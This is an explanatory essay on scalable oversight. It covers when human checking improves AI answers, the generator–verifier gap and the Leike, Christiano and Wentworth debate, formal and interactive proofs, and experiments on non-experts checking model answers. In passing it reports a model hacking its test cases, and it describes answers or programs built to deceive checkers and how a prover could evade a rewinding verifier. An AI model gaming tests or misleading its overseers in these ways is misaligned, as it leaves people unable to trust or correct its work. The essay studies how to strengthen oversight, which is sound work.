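The first term counts correct answers that the person accepts. The second counts correct answers that the person rejects but then finds again, and the third counts wrong answers that the person rejects and replaces with correct ones.

For a maze with a drawn path, if *a* = 0.80, *h* = 0.835 and the person checks perfectly (*c* = 1 and *f* = 0), the team's accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.835, or 96.7 percent, well above what the person or the AI achieves alone.

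Now suppose that the system is right 95 percent of the time and the person only 55 percent. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, measured this level of unaided accuracy on difficult two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Let the person accept 90 percent of correct answers and 50 percent of wrong ones. That is about as well as the experts in *EduPanel* (2026) did when they checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of planted errors and wrongly flagged 10 percent of correct outputs. Out of 1,000 answers, the person would handle them as follows:

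| What the person does | AI right (950 answers) | AI wrong (50 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the answer | 855 | 25 |
| Rejects it and gets the right answer | 52 | 14 |
| Rejects it and gets a wrong answer | 43 | 11 |

The team gets 921 answers right, 29 fewer than the system alone, because the person fixes 14 errors but changes 43 correct answers to wrong ones. Of the 120 answers the person rejects, only 25, or about 21 percent, are wrong.

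Checking improves accuracy when the person repairs more answers than they spoil:

(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)*h* > *a*(1 − *c*)(1 − *h*)

Let *r* be the share of rejected answers that are wrong. A rejection repairs an error with probability *rh* and spoils a correct answer with probability (1 − *r*)(1 − *h*). Repairing is more likely than spoiling exactly when *r* is greater than 1 − *h*. A person who is right 55 percent of the time (*h* = 0.55) therefore needs more than 45 percent of the answers they reject to be wrong.

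In the example, the team would do worse than the system alone even if the person caught all 50 errors, because with 95 false rejections, only 34 percent of rejections would be justified. A person who catches half of the errors can reject only about 3 percent of correct answers before the team does worse than the system alone. If the system's accuracy rises to 99 percent, that limit falls to about 0.6 percent. People may also change how hard they check as systems improve. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how workers who misjudge an AI system's ability adjust their effort, which can keep a better system from improving the team's performance.

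When the person and the system are equally accurate, the condition reduces to *c* > *f*, which means the person only has to accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. Researchers have good reasons to match people and systems in ability, but matching them also makes it much easier for checking to help.

The model assumes that people are as accurate on the questions the system gets wrong as on the others, but in the study by Shi and colleagues they were not. Unaided groups of three raters, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5 percent of all questions, but on only 36.7 percent of those Sonnet got wrong and about 76 percent of those it got right. These two differences largely cancel out, so with the study's figures the required share of justified rejections rises only from 37.5 to about 39 percent.

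The assumption about redoing answers matters more. On a question with two options, rejecting one answer means choosing the other, so every false rejection becomes an error. The team in the example would then be right only 88 percent of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* uses a model in which people correct every error they detect and never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With the same error rate and detection rate, accuracy would be 97.5 percent, and checking could never lower it.

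People know some things that AI models get wrong, but it is hard to tell when to trust the people over the model. In the study by Shi and colleagues, someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the human raters would have been right on 78 percent of the questions, nearly 13 points more than Sonnet alone. The researchers tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-model pairings. Even with the best-performing selection rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the more accurate source alone.

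### Detecting errors without correcting them

An overseer may not have to supply the right answer. A company can block an AI agent's action without knowing what the agent should have done instead. In that case, the person's own accuracy at the task, *h*, drops out of the calculation, and checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)*L* > *a*(1 − *c*)*D*

where *L* is the harm avoided by stopping a wrong answer and *D* is the cost of stopping a correct one. The person in the example stops 25 wrong answers and 95 correct ones out of every 1,000, so the checking pays for itself if letting an error through costs more than 3.8 times as much as a false alarm. For an action that could delete a company's data, it surely does. The share of errors among the answers that get through falls from 5 percent to 2.8 percent. So a person whose corrections make the answers worse can still be useful as a filter.

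Research on groups gives some reason to think rejecting errors is easier than finding correct answers. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems that required them to infer a rule. The groups did about as well as the second-best individual at proposing correct rules and matched the best individual at avoiding implausible ones.

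*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applies this division of labor to competition-level and research-level problems. Its AI system is designed to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid solutions it rejects below a set limit. One component searches for errors, and another separates serious errors from minor or imaginary ones. The system left people 46 percent fewer invalid solutions to review than voting-based methods did. Human experts still had to judge the remaining solutions.

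But a checker has to recognize an error to filter it out, just as they would to correct it. A person who cannot follow a proof will not find the gap in it, and half of the errors in the example still get through. If training favors errors that people tend to miss, *f* will also rise over time.

Assistance that improves people's overall accuracy can also make them miss more unsafe cases. Shi and colleagues asked people to judge whether detailed plans for AI agents were safe. Unaided raters recognized 89.7 percent of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2 and 84.9 percent for raters given one of two kinds of AI assistance. The assisted raters did better on safe plans. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not show that the assistance caused the differences, but an overseer would want to know which kind of mistake had become more common before adopting either method.

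### Answers nobody can check yet

Forecasts, like predictions about reoffending, have no ground truth yet. An expert can check the sources and arithmetic behind an AI system's forecast of next year's inflation, but not whether it will come true. The same goes for a prediction of how a new school policy will affect pupils' earnings in 30 years. In Laughlin's terms, nobody, however capable, has enough information to demonstrate the solution.

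For short-term forecasts, people can wait for the results and record how often the system was right. But a single result is weak evidence of whether it was sensible to trust the system. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications on which an AI system gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judging by the outcomes, the lender was right to follow the advice in the first case and wrong in the second, even though the applications were identical. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the lender had reason to expect the system to do better than the lender would alone.

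That is a reasonable standard for forecasts, but it replaces checking individual answers with trust in a record. A record can show that a system is right 90 percent of the time, but not which forecasts are wrong. As Fok and Weld point out, a person who relies only on past performance cannot do better than whichever has the better record, the person or the system.

For long-run effects, checkers don't even get a track record in time to use it. People will have acted on a 30-year forecast, and replaced the system that made it, long before the forecast comes due. Accuracy on questions that resolve within months may not carry over to decades, because a system can be good at short-term forecasts just because little changes in a few months. Waiting also can't show what would have happened under a policy that nobody adopted. Some researchers therefore work on eliciting latent knowledge, which means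 finding ways to get a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check the report.

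## Is checking an answer easier than producing one?

Even when a question has an answer today, the people overseeing an AI system may be unable to work it out, but judging an answer may take less skill than finding one. Researchers use the term generator–verifier gap for how much harder it is to produce a correct answer than to recognize one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar name for almost the reverse, a failure to pick out the correct answers among several that a model has produced. Unlike a large generator–verifier gap, which helps oversight, a large gap in this second sense hinders it.

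The size of the gap between checking and solving ability limits how capable a system people can oversee. Suppose problems could be ranked by difficulty, and a person can solve them up to level 5 and check answers up to level 8. That person could oversee a system that works at level 7 but not one that works at level 12. If the gap stays fixed, an improving system will eventually produce answers its checkers can't assess, unless they improve too.

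### What NP problems show

The most precise version of this idea comes from computer science. A computer solves or checks something "quickly" if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly.

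Suppose someone has a list of 60 whole numbers, some of them negative, and wants to know whether any selection of them adds up to exactly zero. There are about 2⁶⁰ possible selections, more than a billion billion. But anyone shown a selection that works can confirm it by adding at most 60 numbers, just as anyone shown a path drawn through a maze can confirm it by following the line.

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Many also believed the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow any method for one well-known NP problem must be. In October 2026, AI systems produced proposed refutations of this hypothesis. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai et al., 2026) describes these results as still under review and cites them as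 a reason for caution about unproven assumptions. If the results are right, the gap between checking and solving is narrower for some of these problems than experts had assumed, though P and NP could still be different.

Even a proof that P and NP differ would have little bearing on ordinary work. NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so the proof would show that some easily checked problems are hard to solve, not that hard problems are usually easy to check.

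The definition also requires certificates only for "yes" answers, the same limit that drawn paths have. If no selection from the list adds up to zero, nobody knows a general way to give a short proof of this, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Many other tasks have no agreed test of correctness. For example, nobody has written down a procedure for deciding whether a school policy is good, so there is no running time to measure.

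Checking an answer to a yes-or-no question can't be much harder than producing one, because a checker could always answer the question independently and compare. But an overseer who can't answer the question can't use this method.

### Leike and Christiano against Wentworth

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. He wanted AI systems to do most of the research on making AI safe, while people focused on evaluating the results. His evidence came from formal problems, sports, consumer products, jobs and academic research. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build.

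Leike says that any sport worth watching must be easy for spectators to judge, so sports are a poor sample of human activities. Checking is harder in another of Leike's examples, nutritional supplements. Buyers can't measure what is in them without a laboratory, and many products on the market don't contain what their labels promise.

Leike estimates that an academic paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take 12 hours in total. When NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had separate committees review the same papers, the committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time. But if each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have agreed 62.5 percent of the time, mostly by rejecting the same ones. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both could miss the same flaw.

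Leike also argues, without relying on such comparisons, that if AI safety research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people couldn't make progress on it either, because someone who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else. This shows that people must be able to recognize some good solutions. But a human researcher usually wants colleagues to find the flaws in a proposal, and an AI system trained to win approval may not want that.

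Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked on alignment at OpenAI, made a broader claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano thinks verification is much easier than generation in almost every area of research and development. For example, it is easier to test a graphics chip than to build one, and easier to see that general relativity explains the observations than to come up with the theory.

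John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, countered with a task in which checking is harder than producing. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually halts, but Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Christiano replied that an overseer doesn't have to accept every program. If it isn't obvious that a program halts, the overseer can send it back and ask for another. A simpler example shows why this works. A computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but a person who sees only the product has to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The sender already has the two primes and can include them as a certificate, which makes checking easy again.

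However, sending answers back discards correct answers that are too hard to check, and some of these may be the reason for using a more capable system. It also depends on the checker being able to tell which answers are obviously right. Wentworth pointed out that an adversary would look for wrong answers that seem obviously right.

Wentworth thinks it is easier to write secure software than to verify that software is secure. Christiano agreed that flaws can be very hard to find, but argued that they are easy to confirm once pointed out, and that AI systems could point them out. He had looked at results from a contest for writing innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that lay people could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once the attack was explained to them. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike makes the same argument about bugs.

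Christiano seems to be right about confirming flaws, but the overseer also needs to know when no flaws are left. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and a reviewing system has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Even if each reported flaw is easy to confirm, the program will probably still be unsafe after all the reported flaws are fixed.

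Wentworth also argued that even if counterexamples were common, people would rarely notice them, because they wouldn't recognize the flaws. Christiano suggested looking at fields where people eventually find out the truth. For example, a person who can't follow an argument that some software is vulnerable can watch somebody break into it. This is a good answer for software that people can safely attack, but an overseer can't test a plan for a power grid by letting the grid fail.

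Much of their disagreement is about how many mistakes an overseer can tolerate. Wentworth said that hardly anyone would feel competent to review papers if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write them either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI. If checks catch a cheating system only 10 percent of the time, they have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, chance of catching it at least once in 20 attempts. That may be enough for routine work, where the first 19 failures do limited damage, but it helps little if the first failure is a disaster.

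Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, guessing that Christiano believes the stronger claim that verification is generally easy. If that were true, people could delegate almost anything. One commenter objected that verification only has to be easier than generation, because unnoticed flaws in a keyboard matter little unless making a better keyboard is easier than noticing them. The commenter is right when the choice is between doing a job and delegating it. But someone overseeing a system that works far beyond human ability can't do the job themselves, so checking has to be easy enough for a person to do.

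Leike had already conceded some of this in a 2022 essay, noting that answers built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. The essay leaves open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer isn't allowed to run it. If the code might contain an attack, Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch could be less work than finding the flaw.

### Wei's verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that whether checking is easier than producing depends on the task. A Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to test.

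Wei's "law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five properties make training easier:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- Solutions can be ranked, so that the system learns from being slightly better.

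The law fits how developers now train models, which is to have them attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that pass a check. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But as Wei points out, a benchmark that is hard to verify is unlikely to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so this evidence can't show that AI does worse on tasks that are hard to verify.

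If the law is right, AI systems will surpass people first on tasks where machines can check the answers. This would help oversight, because people could leave the checking to machines. Oversight would become harder if skills learned on these tasks carried over to tasks without a good check. A system that became excellent at mathematics by training on checkable problems might also get better at arguing for an economic policy, but its training would not have made those arguments easier to judge.

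Wei's examples show how easily a check can miss something. Wei says any lay person can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. They can verify that photographs load, but not that the site keeps passwords safe. Wei also suggests preparing checks in advance, such as an answer key or a set of test cases for a program. Models can learn to pass such tests without doing the task. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, often hacked its test cases.

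### Measured gaps

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to measure the gap between producing an answer and checking one. They compared how well a model could generate answers, discriminate between good and flawed answers, and critique an answer by describing its flaws in words. Leike was especially interested in the gap between discriminating and critiquing, since a large one would mean that a model can detect flaws its critiques leave out. That gap was surprisingly small, but it didn't shrink as the models grew. A small gap can mean that a model's critiques include the flaws it detects, or only that it detects few, so the result was modest reassurance even at the time.

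*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested verification on much harder material. Three leading models of 2025 produced 200 step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake, and judged 58 percent correct. Pandit and colleagues then had 29 AI models grade the same steps.

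For each of the three models that had written the solutions, Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of the model's own steps that were correct (the solve rate) with the share of those steps that it graded correctly (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems, which they take as a sign that verifying tends to be easier than solving.

That comparison favors verification. If 58 percent of the steps are correct, a model that calls every step correct will grade 58 percent of them correctly, so it matches the solve rate without checking anything. The averages that Pandit and colleagues report make it possible to work out how often each model accepted correct steps and caught wrong ones:

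| Model doing the checking | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | All steps graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 63% |
| Accepting everything | 100% | 0% | 58% |

GPT-4.1 catches only one wrong step in seven and still scores above the 58 percent. The rates for whole solutions are better evidence of a gap between checking and producing. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only four flawless solutions out of 72, but it could often tell flawless solutions from flawed ones. When it judged whole solutions by all three models, its accuracy, averaged across the two kinds, was 78 percent, where guessing would give 50.

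The results are less encouraging for a weak checker overseeing a strong system. The models that were worst at catching errors were, roughly, also the worst at mathematics, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker may need a basic level of solving ability. Errors by the weakest of the three solvers were also the easiest to catch. Such a checker would therefore have less ability than the system and subtler errors to find.

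Models also find it easier to verify plain facts than to produce them, though for a different reason. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They then asked the models either to name the cure or to say whether a proposed cure was right. In every model family, verification improved before generation. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to name the cure collapsed, while their ability to recognize it faded more slowly.

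Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual gap from the computational gap found in NP problems and from an aesthetic gap, as when people recognize great prose they couldn't write. The factual gap resembles the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. It helps only with facts the checker has already seen, so it helps an overseer little when the system produces something new.

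Recognition can also go wrong in a way that recall doesn't. When the researchers replaced the answer to a question and trained the models on the new version, the models gave only the new answer, but they often still accepted the old one when asked to verify it. The new training hadn't marked the old answer as false. A model like this can look like a good verifier if it isn't tested on outdated claims.

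Research proposals are much closer to what Leike hoped people would evaluate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. An AI model wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

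The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77 percent. The margin of error for a single model is about 10 points either way, so 60 percent is only weak evidence that the model did better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

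The human figure also needs care. Baig and colleagues estimated it by drawing one score for each proposal from researchers in a different discussion pair, and checking which proposal scored higher. The two scores could come from different people. In the 50 proposal pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent. Both figures describe cases chosen for being clear. Before the discussions and without the confidence filter, estimated agreement was 53 percent.

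*TASTE* doesn't measure a generator–verifier gap, because nobody tested how hard it was to write a good proposal. Nobody knows which proposals would have worked, either. A commenter on the announcement also doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. Still, the low initial agreement suggests that evaluating research ideas is hard even for people in the field. Wentworth argues that most of the difficulty in such cases lies in knowing which questions to ask, and that a checker needs that knowledge as much as an author does.

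### Proofs that a computer can check

The best argument for extending the maze finding to superhuman systems comes from mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check requires no mathematical insight, and the program rejects a proof with a gap whether or not its author was honest.

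In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how much work it takes to multiply two matrices (square tables of numbers). Andreas Maier describes the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). According to the proof, the work required by the fastest possible method for very large *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as *n* to the power 9/4. Decades of human work had brought the exponent down only to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2. The exponent has been formalized in Lean, so a routine program can check a result that few people, if any, could have found.

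The theorem also proves that a generator–verifier gap exists for matrix multiplication. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check whether a matrix *C* is the product of *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B*. The checker picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so 20 repetitions miss an error less than once in a million. Each repetition takes work proportional to *n*². For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that is 10⁸ operations, compared with 10⁹ for the best possible multiplication method. This ratio grows only as the fourth root of *n*.

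A proof assistant can check that a proof is correct, but people still have to check that the formal theorem says what they meant. For matrix multiplication, they have to check how the formal text defines the exponent, which operations it counts and what kind of numbers the matrices contain. They also have to check that the proof doesn't assume something unproven, though Lean can list the assumptions automatically.

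*Why would you ruin your career?*, published by Live Science in September 2026, covers a computer-checked proof by OpenAI's AI agents that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, as Terence Tao reported, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen with no outside force. The clause about the outside force makes these different theorems, and someone who wanted the second could be misled by a flawless proof of the first. But reading a theorem carefully is far less work than reading its proof, and far more people can do it.

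This success probably extends to any task that people can state completely in a formal language. Many programs qualify in principle, although writing down everything a program should do can take as much work as writing the program. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call Lean a perfect verifier of limited use, since it can't process every mathematical proof. Lean also can't check a medical diagnosis or a proposal for safety research, because nobody can state in Lean what would make either one good.

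### Interactive proofs and rewinding

A formal proof has to spell out every step, and for a very long computation even routine checking may take too long. Interactive proofs avoid this by having a weak verifier ask a powerful but untrusted prover partly random questions about a result it claims. The method must let an honest prover always convince the verifier of a true claim, while giving a dishonest one only a small chance of convincing it of a false claim. If a false claim has a one-in-three chance of surviving one round, its chance of surviving 20 independent rounds is less than one in three billion.

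Guan and colleagues want to apply this idea to computations that draw on human judgment. In one of their examples, an AI system reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. A human expert could check the report by reading all the records, but even one such check would be expensive, and developers would need many to train a model.

Their method requires the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small share of the individual judgments change. The prover commits to an answer for every judgment. If the final result is wrong but the rest of the calculation is right, more than that share of the answers must be wrong, so a random sample will probably expose one. For example, if the result can withstand changes to 10 percent of the judgments and the prover's result is false, the chance that 50 randomly chosen judgments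 are all right is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. Other questions test the rest of the calculation.

A dishonest prover could try to avoid being caught by adapting each answer to the verifier's other questions. A verifier that controls the computer running an AI model can prevent this by rewinding the model, which means saving its state and restoring it before each question. Earlier methods either needed much more work from the verifier or assumed, as debate between AI systems does, that at least one of the systems is telling the truth.

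Guan and colleagues tried the method on a toy problem. A simple classifier made many guesses at a handwritten digit, seeing six pixels at a time, and a majority vote decided the result. With about 67 million (2²⁶) guesses, the verifier had to look up only about 80 and took an eighth of the time needed to run the whole computation. With fewer than about seven million guesses, checking was slower than doing the computation directly.

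The method saves the verifier work by giving the honest prover more. In the largest tests, the prover took about 60 times as long as simply running the computation, though the overhead would be smaller if each judgment took more work. Guan and colleagues assumed that saving and restoring the prover takes no resources, which wouldn't be true for a large AI model. The guarantee also fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. The toy problem didn't really need the method, because, as they acknowledge, a verifier could have estimated the majority without any prover by sampling about as many guesses.

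The need for robustness rules out some of the cases that matter most to an overseer. Whether most of a company's records are in order is a robust question when the margin is wide, but whether any record reveals a crime is not, because a single judgment can change the answer and a random sample will probably miss the record in question. A search for one hidden flaw in a large program has the same problem. Even where the method applies, it confirms only that the system combined the human judgments correctly, so if the experts would misjudge the records, the verifier will confirm a wrong result.

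## How well do people check AI answers outside their own knowledge?

A method that can check a long computation still leaves some judgments to people, who may know little about the subject. Since 2022, several experiments have measured how well people judge AI answers in unfamiliar fields. The first result was encouraging, but later work has made it look less encouraging.

### Chatting with an unreliable model

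In their sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option questions. QuALITY contains the questions about long stories that participants had five minutes to answer. MMLU consists largely of practice exam questions for students and professionals, many of which require specialized knowledge. Participants could ask a chatbot anything they liked before answering. The chatbot made frequent mistakes, but people who used it did better than either the chatbot or people working alone:

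| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot, with the best prompting method tested | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The experiment was small. Five people worked on each set, and the researchers left out the two best performers, one from each group, because they had beaten the chatbot without help and so didn't count as non-experts. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question, although participants improved by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves.

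Participants became too sure of themselves. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54 percent when working alone to 80 percent with the chatbot. When the researchers combined participants' votes, answers with 99 percent confidence, the highest possible, were right only 81 percent of the time.

On the story questions, one participant's most reliable method was to ask the chatbot for a quotation that contained the answer. The story was on the screen, so the participant could find the passage and read it. This check is quick, and it works because the participant lacked only the time to read the story.

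On the exam questions, participants asked the chatbot about individual facts before asking the whole question. They also restarted the chat and asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question to see whether the answers agreed. This can expose inconsistent answers, but it only checks the model's answers against each other. Participants sometimes accepted false statements that sounded confident and plausible. Fok and Weld counted both sets of questions as ones where people could verify the answer, but that description fits the stories much better than the exams.

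### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues later analyzed the transcripts of these conversations, along with those from a replication that used a stronger model. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who restarted the chat at least once were also less likely to be right. If cross-examining the chatbot had produced the gains, people who sent more messages or restarted the chat would more likely have done better. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer on the rest.

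A rough calculation shows that this strategy could explain the whole gain on MMLU. If people either know an answer or guess among the four options, they must know about 43 percent of the answers to score 57.2 percent alone, because 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 is about 0.57. If they accept the chatbot's answer to every other question, and it is right 57.2 percent of the time on those too, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76 percent, which is close to the participants' actual score of 75.4 percent.

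The chatbot was probably less accurate on the questions that people didn't know, so they may have done some real checking as well. We can't tell from the lengths of the conversations, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people use.

On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and answer accuracy. They think this is because the time limit kept people from reading the whole story, so they already knew few of the answers. The story questions therefore remain better evidence that people can check answers they could not have given themselves, although they could consult the text.

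Deferring to the model when unsure works only while people know things the model doesn't. Once the model knows everything its checker knows, the checker's own answers add nothing, and the model's remaining mistakes are all on questions where the checker defers.

### Questioning a model about law, medicine and Lojban

To test whether people could do more than this, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer. Each of 192 online workers received four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. They first guessed the answer, then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, for as long as they wanted, about seven minutes per question. They could not use the web. The researchers taught them the questioning strategies that Bowman's participants had found helpful and told them that the model was usually right. Its direct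 answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent if they had accepted its direct answer every time.

The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each person, and people got 72 of them right. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that people rejected about 175 of the model's answers, and that 41 percent of the rejected answers were wrong. On questions with two options, rejecting answers improves accuracy only if more than half of the rejected answers are wrong.

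Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations to see what had gone well. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the correct answer. In another 12, the person apparently chose the right answer by mistake, broke the rules, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, the person caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both.

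These 40 cases show that people can sometimes check answers in fields they don't know, using only the model as a source. But most of their help came from the model's inconsistency. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model whose false beliefs were consistent, or that was good at deceiving people.

Half of the participants also read an argument from the model for each of the two answers before questioning it. They scored 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. In an unplanned analysis, people who had read both arguments did clearly better on the questions the model had answered incorrectly and showed no sign of doing worse on the rest. Reading both arguments may therefore have made people less willing to accept the model's wrong answers, but a new experiment is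 needed to confirm this.

### Researching an answer that the model has already given

The workers in this experiment may have lacked time, motivation or a source they could trust. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried to provide all three. They paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Before researching each question, participants read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

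One question asked which of two Lojban sentences, differing by one word, meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 wrote that *klaku* meant "cry" and *krixa* meant "scream", and suggested looking up both words. Anyone who finds a Lojban dictionary can do that quickly. But experts thought only about 40 percent of GPT-4's suggestions were likely to help a non-expert's research.

People who received the list were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those who did not. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. As in the earlier experiment, participants would have done at least as well by accepting every answer from the model.

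Researching GPT-4's answers made participants more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This still happened after the researchers offered the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits what one already believes. They suspect that participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. For example, a wrong legal answer may state a real rule correctly but misapply it, so looking up the rule confirms only the part that was right. The research did have some value, since participants moved less toward GPT-4's wrong answers than toward its correct ones.

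Ten more people answered the same questions using web searches without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50 and 58 percent. This group was too small for a firm comparison and was not randomly assigned, but its two best scores show that a non-expert could find most of the answers. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have pulled people's scores toward its own accuracy of 75 percent, which would help people who are weak at research and hold back those who are strong at it.

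Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple kinds of help and that their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They also point out that an overseer may be able to guess the model's answer even if it is hidden. For example, someone assessing whether a highly capable system is trustworthy can expect its answer to be yes. Having seen the system do well at many other things, the overseer may be inclined to believe that answer before looking at any evidence.

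### Quoted evidence and written verdicts

Checking single facts is a narrower task than answering a legal question, and people can more often look up what they need. Jain and colleagues studied fact-checking with 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot wrote in replies to real users. They trained a separate AI to help people check these sentences. For each one, it identifies the claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. Three people specially trained in fact-checking had rated each sentence, and their majority vote was the ground truth.

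In one example, the fact-checker assesses the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It quotes one source that gives the adult requirement as 40 milligrams a day and another that gives the content of strawberries as 58.8 milligrams per 100 grams. A reader who knew neither figure can see that together they support the claim.

The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences, while online workers, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right 75.1 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore looked for sentences on which people might still do better. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and measured its confidence as the share of remaining runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or less, the fact-checker was right 60.5 percent of the time,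 compared with 71.3 percent for the workers' majority vote. Using the workers' votes for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

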